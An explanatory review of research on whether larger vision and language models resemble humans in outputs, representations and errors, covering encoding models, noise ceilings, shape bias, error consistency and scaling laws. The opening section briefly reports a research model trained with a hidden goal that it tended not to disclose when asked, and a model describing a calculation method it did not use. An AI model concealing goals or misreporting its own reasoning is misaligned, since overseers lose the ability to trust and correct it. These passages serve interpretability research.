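# Whether Larger Vision and Language Models Process Information More Like Humans

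## What it means for a model to process like a human, and how it is measured

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until a vision model can name the objects in photographs or a language model can predict the next word of a text. Nobody designs the steps the network takes from input to output. Brains also turn images and sentences into patterns of activity across many cells, so neuroscientists and psychologists use these networks as models of human vision and language, and study how closely the two resemble each other. The networks have meanwhile grown by orders of magnitude. Larger ones look more like people on some measures, but on others the resemblance levels off or shrinks. Part of this disagreement arises because people use "human-like" for several different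 claims.

The question also matters for checking what a model has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of the language model Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked, but their tools detected traces of it in the model's internal activity. Such inspection is slow, because a person needs a few hours to understand what the tools show for a prompt of a few dozen words. If capable models came to represent the world as people do, an inspector might recognise what a model had learned without having to decipher it, though whether human-likeness brings that benefit is a separate question.

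### Outputs, representations and computations

A model can resemble a person in its outputs (the answers it gives), its representations (the patterns of internal activity that encode what it sees or reads), or its computation (the operations that lead from the encoded question to the answer).

Take the sum 36 + 59. Claude answers 95, as a person would. Anthropic traced how one version of the model arrives there and found two paths running in parallel: one estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and the model combines them. Yet when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its answer matches a schoolchild's, and so does its account of the method, but the computation does not. (Anthropic compared the model with the textbook procedure, not with recordings of people doing sums, and some people surely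 estimate too.)

Such models represent numbers in an unfamiliar form. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three smaller language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could describe a model's activity for a number *a* as a linear term plus positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 sit at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. To add, the model in effect rotates one number's position by the other's. For 6 + 9, this is like moving a clock hand nine places from 6 on a ten-hour dial, which lands it on 5, the last digit of 15.

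To test whether a model relies on this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, replaced its activity for the first number with activity from a different sum, and measured how much the score of that other sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, copying in the real activity raised the score by 8.34 units. Approximating that activity with their fitted circles and line raised it by 7.21, and approximating it with a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. The circles and line worked less well for multiplication by 1.5, so the circles are probably not everything the model encodes about numbers.

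The way a model represents months can differ from the way it calculates with them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's activity for the twelve months forms a circle, which is how many people would draw a year. But the model answers by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then mapping 14 to February, rather than by stepping around that circle. The circles it uses for the sum have periods that suit base-10 addition, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not 12. The same 28 units in one layer do this addition in every task of the kind that Feucht and colleagues tried. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same experiments, reports that changing the internal sum changed the model's answer to a different month.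 The researchers had to amplify the circles to many times their natural strength to do this, and they call their story "compelling, but incomplete".

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama answers every question correctly when the month's number and the offset add up to 12 or less, but its accuracy falls to 36.3% over all sums up to 96. A test limited to the easier questions could not show whether a model steps around the calendar or adds in base ten.

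These cases come from particular models, but Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version for a very simple kind of network. The network multiplies its input by one set of weights to get an internal representation, then multiplies that by a second set to get its output. If the weights are single numbers, 2 followed by 3 gives the same output as 6 followed by 1, but the value in the middle differs threefold. Matrices allow far more variation, because applying any invertible transformation to the first set and its inverse to the second leaves the output unchanged. They found weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of categories perfectly while the internal representations of the items traced the shape of an elephant. They also showed the reverse, that the same representations can serve different functions.

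This freedom has limits. Among networks that solve the task, those with the smallest weights and those that withstand random disturbance of their weights must use representations whose pattern of similarities depends only on the training data. Robustness to noisy inputs imposes no such constraint, and neither does good performance on new examples. Simulations with more realistic, nonlinear networks gave the same results. A match between a model's representations and a brain's therefore provides information that matching answers do not, because the model could have produced the same answers with quite different representations.

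It is safer to infer a difference in representations from a difference in outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final readout accounts for the whole difference.

Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the correct answers, while behavioural fit compares them with people's responses, including their mistakes. A model that makes no errors on a task people find hard has perfect accuracy but poor behavioural fit. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) measure behavioural fit on 240 images by correlating a model's pattern of confusions, meaning which objects it mistakes for which others, with the pattern in primates.

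### Three kinds of scale

"Larger" is ambiguous too. It can refer to a model's number of parameters, the amount of data it trained on, or its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation puts compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training samples, so if compute is fixed, a larger network has to train on fewer samples. Gokce and Schrimpf found that this approximation fails across different designs of vision model, so they fitted the relation from their own runs. Data can also be counted with or without repeats. A network that goes through a thousand pictures a hundred times has seen 100,000 samples but only a thousand different pictures.

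Task accuracy usually rises with all of these, but it is a result of scale and not a form of it.

The easiest way to study scale is to download finished models of various sizes and compare them, but such models differ in much besides size. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used models from two families, OPT and LLaMA, each of which includes a network of 66 billion parameters. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and LLaMA on 1.4 trillion, nearly eight times as many. The LLaMA models predicted brain activity marginally better, and their best layers were relatively early in the network, while OPT's were about three quarters of the way through. Antonello and colleagues suspect that the extra data explains the better prediction, but the families also differ in architecture (at 66 billion parameters, OPT has 64 layers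 and LLaMA 80), so the comparison cannot confirm this. To estimate the effect of parameter count, they compared only the six OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

A cleaner design trains every model from scratch, as Gokce and Schrimpf did with more than 600 vision models. They varied the width of one standard network in steps from one-sixteenth to four times its normal width, and cut the training sets to as few as one image per category, so that parameters and data could vary separately. Some confounding remains because two of the model families used their original developers' training recipes, while the rest shared a common one. Comparisons within a family are therefore more reliable than comparisons between families.

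### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression, separate from the vision or language model being studied, that predicts brain recordings from that model's internal activity. Neural fit is how well the regression predicts recordings that were not used to fit it.

In a typical study, Antonello and colleagues scanned three people while they listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, called voxels, as a stand-in for neural activity. They then ran the text of the same stories through a language model and recorded the activity of one layer as a list of numbers for each word (768 in the smallest OPT model, 12,288 in the largest). They resampled these lists to match the scanner's rate of one image every two seconds. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, they gave the regression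 the model's activity from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier.

Antonello and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each voxel, finding one weight per predictor so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the recorded signal over some 33,000 time points. With four delays, the largest OPT model supplies 49,152 predictors, more than there are time points, so an unrestricted regression could reproduce the recordings exactly without learning anything general. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Finally, they applied the fitted weights to stories that had not been used in the fitting and correlated the predicted signal with the recorded one.

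Vision studies use the same method with images. Gokce and Schrimpf measured fit to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, using the responses at 168 electrodes to 2,560 images. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of the images, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated the split ten times.

Choosing the best-scoring of many layers can inflate a model's score, because that layer does best on a given dataset partly by chance. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers using the same recordings they used for scoring, but they also checked the scores against a private set of recordings and found almost perfect agreement.

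### Noise ceilings

Brain recordings differ even when the same person hears the same story twice. A model that captured everything systematic about the brain's response would still miss this random variation. An ordinary correlation would therefore make it look like a poor model, as Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) explain in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*. The solution is to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach, and divide the model's score by it. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.35 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.70, the normalised score is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50.

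A model whose correlation with human data is half the maximum possible explains only a quarter of the explainable variance, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. For example, if the correlation is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.70, the model explains about 12% of the total variance out of a possible 49%. Some published scores are based on correlation and others on explained variance, so readers have to check which one a study uses.

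To estimate the ceiling, Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times and applied a formula from Schoppe and colleagues:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise power / (*N* × signal power))

Here *N* is the number of repetitions, signal power is the variance that a perfect model could predict, and noise power is the rest. With ten repetitions, a ceiling of 0.70 means that the noise in a single playing is about ten times as strong as the signal. With one playing, the ceiling would be only about 0.30, and the same model, with the same normalised score of 0.50, would show a raw correlation of 0.15. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore hardly comparable. Normalised scores are also less reliable where the estimated ceiling is very low, because chance alone can push a model's raw correlation above it. Antonello and colleagues set every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25 to reduce this problem.

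There are several ways to estimate a ceiling, and they do not all measure the same thing. One is to split the repetitions at random into two halves and see how well the average of one half predicts the other, as *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes. Repetition is a problem with stories, because hearing a story again is not the same experience as hearing it for the first time. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore uses the agreement between different listeners as its ceiling.

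In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose agreement between brains as the standard for evaluating models. A model would count as brain-like, on a chosen measure, if it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. Agreement between individuals is usually lower than the ceiling from repeated recordings of one individual, so a model can nearly reach the level of agreement between individuals while falling well short of that ceiling. Feather and colleagues report that, on common vision benchmarks, models already predict neural activity about 90% as well as one individual's brain predicts another's. In a frontal region of the primate brain, the best models remain far below that level.

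A high normalised score means that a linear readout of one layer captures much of the predictable signal in a brain area. Antonello and colleagues write that a model that predicts the brain well across new stimuli must also use representations similar to the brain's. Critics of neural fit dispute this inference.

### Comparing distances instead

Regression has to learn how a model's units map onto voxels or electrodes. Representational similarity analysis, introduced by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoids this by comparing distances. Researchers show the same stimuli to the brain and to the model, then measure how much the activity patterns within each system differ for every pair of stimuli. This gives a table of distances for each system, which captures the distinctions that the system emphasises and those it plays down, as Nili, Wingfield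 and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. The researchers then correlate the two tables. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used this method to compare fMRI, scalp electrical recordings and the layers of a network for 24 objects, which make 276 pairs.

A model can do well by linear regression and badly by similarity analysis, or the reverse, on the same brain and the same pictures, because the two methods respond differently to changes in scale. If a model's activity is stretched along one direction, a regression can shrink the corresponding weight, so its predictions need hardly change. But the stretching changes the distances between stimuli, which changes the result of a similarity analysis.

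### Base and post-trained language models

The distinction between base and post-trained language models applies to all of these measures. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests; preference training, which rewards the answers that people rate higher; and reasoning training, which rewards correct answers reached step by step. Post-training leaves the number of parameters essentially unchanged, so two models of equal size can behave very differently. A study that compares a small base model with a large chatbot varies both scale and post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that most earlier work on models as stand-ins for human participants used post-trained models, because they are easy to get and prompt.

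Binz and colleagues measured behavioural fit by giving each model transcripts of psychology experiments and recording the probability it assigned to what the participant did next. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better fit. In one transcript, a participant judging whether strings of letters are English words rejects "seaplane". A model that assigns 90% to the correct key and 10% to the key the participant pressed scores 2.30 on that item, while a model that assigns 50% to each scores 0.69. The second model fits this participant better, even though it is worse at recognising English words.

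## Shape preference and error patterns in larger image models

The best-known comparison of human and machine object recognition is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses pictures whose shape and texture come from different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Researchers make these pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. A person or a model then assigns each picture to one of 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, car and bottle.

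The set contains 1,280 pictures. Researchers leave out the 80 in which shape and texture come from the same category, as Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* From the answers to the rest they compute

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model gives the shape category for 240 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture category for 720, and some other category for the remaining 240, its shape bias is 240 / 960, or 25%. The calculation excludes the 240 answers that match neither cue. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have classified by texture. For this reason, shape bias should be reported alongside accuracy.

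People have a shape bias of about 96%, while most image models score around 20 to 30%, according to Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. Their model, ViT-22B, reached 87%, a record at the time. It has 22 billion parameters, and the largest comparable vision transformer before it had 4 billion. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other, whereas convolutional networks, the older design, build up a description from small neighbourhoods of the image.

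ViT-22B trained on about 4 billion images, whereas most of the models it outscored had trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Parameters, data and training compute all increased together, so it is unclear from the 87% result which of them mattered.

### Whether models and people fail on the same pictures

Error consistency can be computed for any set of pictures. It starts from how often two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. On its own this number misleads, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for that:

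kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent observers with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, it equals *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 88 pictures, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Each observer misses ten pictures, and they share four of those misses, compared with one expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they miss exactly the same pictures, 0 means their misses overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means they tend to miss different pictures.

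Clear photographs produce too few errors for a useful comparison, so researchers use distorted ones. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on the same 17 sets of pictures, collecting 85,120 responses from the people. Five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and photographs in the style of paintings. The other twelve contained photographs with changes such as noise, low contrast, blur or rotation. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. This limited the brain's feedback processing, which most of the models lack.

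Averaged over the 17 sets, the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.138 to 0.281. Error consistency between models was much higher. On sketches, for example, it was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks with different designs. Error consistency between people was also higher than between models and people. Geirhos and colleagues plot the human level but give no number for it, and they call the remaining gap substantial.

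A more recent analysis of the same human data, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), still finds the gap. It groups the distortions by how far each lowered human accuracy, because a given level of blur and a given level of contrast may not be equally hard. People did better than guessing in 54 of the 65 distorted conditions, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the agreement between people in that range. In the hardest group, where people were close to guessing, their errors hardly coincided even with each other's, so a model could not be expected to match them. The one exception to the gap was under mild distortion. When a model and a person both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong label about as often as a second person did.

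### Parameters and data

Geirhos and colleagues ran a regression across their 52 models to see which factors were associated with human-like errors. Models trained on more than ImageNet had significantly higher error consistency with humans, and transformers had a smaller advantage over convolutional networks on the same measure. The regression did not include parameter count, but the published scores allow comparisons between models of different sizes that belong to the same family and were trained on the same images.

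| Model | Training images | Accuracy on distorted pictures | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 million | 0.521 | 0.201 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 0.584 | 0.190 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50, normal width | 14 million | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50, triple width | 14 million | 0.679 | 0.228 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101, normal width | 14 million | 0.672 | 0.252 |
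| BiT-M ResNet-101, triple width | 14 million | 0.682 | 0.204 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |

A ResNet's name gives its number of layers. Going from 18 layers to 152 raised accuracy on distorted pictures from 0.521 to 0.584, but error consistency stayed at about 0.2. In the BiT-M models, which are ResNets trained on 14 million images, widening the network at a fixed depth lowered error consistency in all three available comparisons. (The third, not in the table, is a 152-layer network that went from 0.243 to 0.233 when its width doubled.) Three ImageNet vision transformers of increasing size had error consistencies of 0.216, 0.223 and 0.222. Most of these differences are small, and the regression left unexplained variation of about 0.02 between models, so they are weak evidence that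 size lowers error consistency, but better evidence that adding parameters alone does not bring a model's errors closer to people's.

More training data helped on average, but not steadily. A 50-layer ResNet scored 0.208 with 1.3 million images, 0.240 with 14 million and 0.211 with 940 million, although the three versions also differed in their labels and training recipes. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images labeled by another model, was the most accurate of the 52 models and among the least human-like in its errors.

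CLIP, which was trained to match images to text using 400 million pairs, had the highest error consistency, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data was an unlikely explanation, since Noisy Student had almost as much. To test whether CLIP simply had better labels, they relabelled all of ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result, but it did not noticeably improve. The matching objective alone was not enough either, because a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly. They concluded that the objective and the transformer architecture work in combination.

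More accurate models make more human-like errors on some sets of pictures but not on others. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs), people were more robust than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, where models beat people, the more robust models were no more human-like. This may be because a model that is less accurate than people can become more like them by failing less often on pictures they find easy. Once it passes human accuracy, its further gains may be unrelated to what people find hard.

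Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models resemble each other because they exploit the same shortcuts, meaning regularities that happen to work in a particular training set. If so, changing the training data should alter a model's errors more than changing its design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet redrawn in the style of paintings, had an error consistency of only 0.10. On silhouettes, however, the two pairs scored almost the same (0.71 for the first and 0.67 for the second), so shortcuts in the data are probably not the whole explanation.

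### Changing the training and keeping the size

Models of the same size can differ widely in error consistency, which suggests that size is not the main cause. Dehghani and colleagues made three versions of ViT-22B by fine-tuning it (training it further) on ImageNet pictures at three resolutions. On the distorted sets, the lowest-resolution version had an accuracy of 0.837 and an error consistency of 0.197, while the highest-resolution version had a lower accuracy, 0.639, but a higher error consistency, 0.281. All three versions have the same 22 billion parameters and the same 4 billion training images, yet this gap in error consistency is more than four times the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

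Geirhos and colleagues also tested five networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on the same underlying photographs but with different strengths of adversarial training. This method makes small alterations to the pictures, chosen to make the network fail. Shape bias rose with each increase in strength, and error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240. But rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%, so the networks did not become more human-like in every respect.

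The highest shape biases come from image generators, which were not built to classify pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three of them into classifiers: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. To classify the cat with elephant skin using Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they add random noise to the picture and have the generator remove it while following the prompt "A bad photo of a cat". They repeat this for elephant and the other 14 categories, over many levels of noise, and choose the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original. Parti instead calculates directly how probable the picture is under each prompt.

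Imagen's shape bias was 99%, Stable Diffusion's 93% and Parti's 92%, the same range as individual people. All three models are smaller than ViT-22B and were trained on less data. Imagen also had an error consistency of 0.309, the highest of any model in the comparison but well below the consistency between people. Imagen may have benefited from working on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, because shrinking a picture removes fine texture. Low resolution cannot be the only reason for the high shape biases, though, because Stable Diffusion worked at 512 by 512.

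Jaini and colleagues suspected the noise. Random noise hides fine detail before it hides the overall outline, so a model that learns to see through noise may come to depend on outlines. They added the same kind of noise to the training pictures of an ordinary ResNet-50:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted pictures | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
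| Noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and in the test | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The network gained no parameters and no new photographs, but it trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, which took more compute. The 57% figure better reflects what the network learned, because to reach 78%, Jaini and colleagues also had to add noise to the test pictures, which hides some of the texture. With the noise, the shape bias is closer to the human value, but accuracy falls and the errors become less human-like than the standard network's.

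### Higher shape bias with less human errors

A similar split appears in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* by Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021). They fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures that they had rotated, blurred, recoloured, partly covered or otherwise altered. Both networks became more shape-biased, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell significantly, while the transformer's did not change significantly.

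The two measures can diverge because they count different answers. Shape bias includes only answers that match the picture's shape or its texture. If a network calls the elephant-skinned cat a bicycle, that answer doesn't affect shape bias, but it counts as an error in kappa. Parti, one of the generative classifiers, had a shape bias of 92% and an error consistency of 0.23, while CLIP had a lower shape bias (57%) but a higher error consistency (0.28).

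Kappa measures whether observers err on the same pictures, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. If a person mistakes a car for a truck and a model mistakes the same car for a dog, they count as agreeing. Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of errors over all 240 possible confusions between the 16 categories, a finer measure related to the confusion patterns in Gokce and Schrimpf's scaling study. The vision transformers were closer to people than the ResNet by kappa, but the ResNet was closer by the finer measure. Which architecture seems more human-like can therefore depend on how researchers compare errors, even with the same models and pictures.

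### Vision-language models

Many newer systems connect an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such models the cue-conflict pictures and a list of the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, with an average of 61.6%. The average was slightly higher, at 63.9%, when they asked for a short description instead. Unlike an ordinary ResNet-50, most of the models chose shape more often than texture, but none came close to the shape bias of people. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-4V and the first Gemini Pro Vision, so later systems may score differently.

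The size of the language model had no consistent effect on shape bias. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT use the same image encoder with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Their shape biases were 0.2%, 2.7% and 3.9% below the encoder's own, and only the last difference was statistically significant. In the older LLaVA 1.5, shape bias was higher than the encoder's, by 1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version and 4.2% in the 13-billion-parameter version.

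The wording of the question mattered more. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by searching for suitable prompts, with little change in accuracy. Jaini and colleagues found a swing of the same size in CLIP, whose shape bias was 80% when they described each category with one phrase and 57% when they averaged over 80 phrases. People respond to instructions too, though when told to ignore shape and name the texture, they still followed shape in about 70% of the relevant answers. A published shape bias for a vision-language model depends on both the model and the prompt, so a difference of 20 percentage points between two models may mean little if the researchers asked in different ways.

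Gavrikov and colleagues also examined how three of the models reached their answers. The encoder's output seems to contain both shape and texture cues, since prompts can bring out either, but the language model assigns almost all the probability to the answer matching one of them. In the smallest LLaVA-NeXT, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the pictures. For the elephant-skinned cat, the second most probable answer after "cat" was usually not "elephant".

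### Is the cue-conflict test a fair measure?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that three flaws in the original test exaggerated the contrast between people and machines. First, a picture with the "texture" of a chair contains recognisable pieces of chairs, so the cue is not purely texture. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers far more of the picture than the shape cue does. Third, the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

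A more basic objection is that a forced choice shows which cue a model follows when two conflict, but the model may also depend heavily on the other cue. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. For local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they used a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered pictures, and this time the people chose from a list of words.

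Shuffling tiles leaves texture intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should still perform well on shuffled images. But the standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its original accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 80% when texture was reduced and 83% when overall shape was disrupted. People's accuracy also fell most when local shape was disrupted, but they kept 76% of it. This suggests that older convolutional networks depend on local shape, and differ from people mainly in how much accuracy they lose when it is disrupted.

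The new test has weaknesses too. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the 80% is probably higher than it would be with no texture at all. Shuffled tiles also create false edges along their borders, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Like the cue-conflict test, the method does not show which parts of a picture an observer relied on, which researchers study separately with maps of the regions people use.

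Even so, results on the new test, like those on the older ones, depend on training. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the standard version with the same architecture. They attribute the gain to longer training, more varied alterations of the training pictures and stronger safeguards against overfitting. Of the networks they tested, those trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern. Xu and colleagues likewise found that such models matched human errors most consistently across levels of difficulty.

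## Six hundred vision models compared with the monkey visual system

The studies of recognition errors looked only at networks' answers, and most of them compared networks that were already trained and differed in several ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf largely avoided these uncontrolled differences by training more than 600 models themselves, and they measured how closely each model matched primates in both behaviour and neural activity. As training compute increased, the behavioural match kept improving while the neural match levelled off.

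### The recordings and the behavioural test

Object recognition in monkeys and people depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the back of the brain to the temporal lobe. Neurons in the first area, V1, respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle in one small part of the view. Signals pass from there through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to particular kinds of object.

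Gokce and Schrimpf used existing recordings from all four areas in macaque monkeys:

| Area | Recorded from | Pictures shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 102 neurons | 315 textures |
| V2 | 103 neurons | 315 textures |
| V4 | 88 electrodes | 2,560 pictures of objects |
| IT | 168 electrodes | 2,560 pictures of objects |

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), a follow-up that reuses these recordings, describes the pictures. The textures imitate the statistics of natural surfaces, and some are noise versions that keep only part of those statistics. The object pictures are grey computer renderings of objects from eight categories, shown at varying positions, sizes and angles on unrelated natural backgrounds.

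For the behavioural test, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a simple classifier to each network's activity on 2,160 labelled pictures, then compared the classifier's confusions on another 240 pictures with those of primates. They normalised every score, neural or behavioural, by its ceiling.

### The networks

The suite covers six designs. AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, ViT is a vision transformer, and CORnet-S is a brain-inspired convolutional network with recurrent loops. The models range in size from about 150,000 parameters to 304 million.

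Each network learned to classify pictures from either ImageNet or EcoSet, which has more than 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories that its makers chose to reflect the objects people deal with. Gokce and Schrimpf used the full collections and also subsets with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 pictures per category, so the smallest training set had 565 pictures.

Most of the networks went through their training set 100 times, regardless of its size. A network with a larger set therefore processed more distinct pictures and more pictures in total, and the results do not separate these two effects.

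### The two curves

Gokce and Schrimpf fitted one curve to the behavioural scores and another to the neural scores. If C is the number of operations used in training, divided by 10^13, the curves are

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

The first number on the right is the limit that the score approaches as compute grows, and the second term is how far the score is below that limit. For a training run of 10^21 operations, C is 10^8, so C^−0.06 is 10^−0.48, or 0.33. The behavioural score is then 1 − 1.4 × 0.33, or about 0.54. The same steps give a neural score of 0.45.

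| Training operations | Behavioural fit | Neural fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^17 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10^19 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10^21 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10^23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10^25 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Ten times more compute shrinks the remaining distance to the limit by 13% for behavioural fit and by 31% for neural fit. Neural fit therefore gets close to its limit early, but that limit is less than half the maximum possible score. Behavioural fit has a much higher limit and approaches it very slowly. A behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations, ten million times the largest figure in the table.

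The last three rows are extrapolations, or close to it. According to the follow-up, the largest network needs about 1.7 × 10^17 operations to process the full training set once. Learning from the pictures takes roughly three times as many, so 100 passes would take about 5 × 10^19 operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested. That range is modest by current standards. ViT-22B, the shape-biased model from the cue-conflict tests, has about 70 times as many parameters as their largest network and was trained on billions of pictures.

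The behavioural limit of 1 also comes from the fitted curve, and no model came near it. The data probably do not determine this limit. For example, the curve 0.8 − 1.3 × C^−0.085 stays within 0.015 of the published one from 10^16 to 10^20 operations but levels off at 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that behavioural fit was still rising at the largest scales tested, but weak evidence that it would ever become perfect.

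The behavioural and neural scores are each a share of the maximum on their own test, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A behavioural score of 0.54 and a neural score of 0.45 therefore do not mean that a model's behaviour is more like a primate's than its internal representations of pictures are.

### More pictures or more parameters

Larger networks and larger training sets both improved the overall score, which averages the four brain areas and behaviour, but the added data helped more. When Gokce and Schrimpf enlarged the networks and kept the full training sets, the fitted curve for the score levelled off at 0.44. It levelled off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet when they enlarged the training set instead.

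They also fitted the two together:

shortfall from a perfect score = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training samples. The second term is the shortfall due to too small a network, the third is the shortfall due to too little data, and E is what would remain with unlimited parameters and data. From the fitted values, they calculated that the best way to allocate compute is to increase D in proportion to compute to the power 0.7 and N in proportion to compute to the power 0.3. With ten times the compute, this means training a network only twice as large on about five times as many samples.

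The kind of picture matters as well as the number. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNet-18 on several other collections. A version of ImageNet with 11 million pictures gave about the fit that the curves predict, but Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs of scenes instead of objects, gave a worse fit than its size would suggest. Training on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits hardly improved the fit.

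### Different areas, different gains

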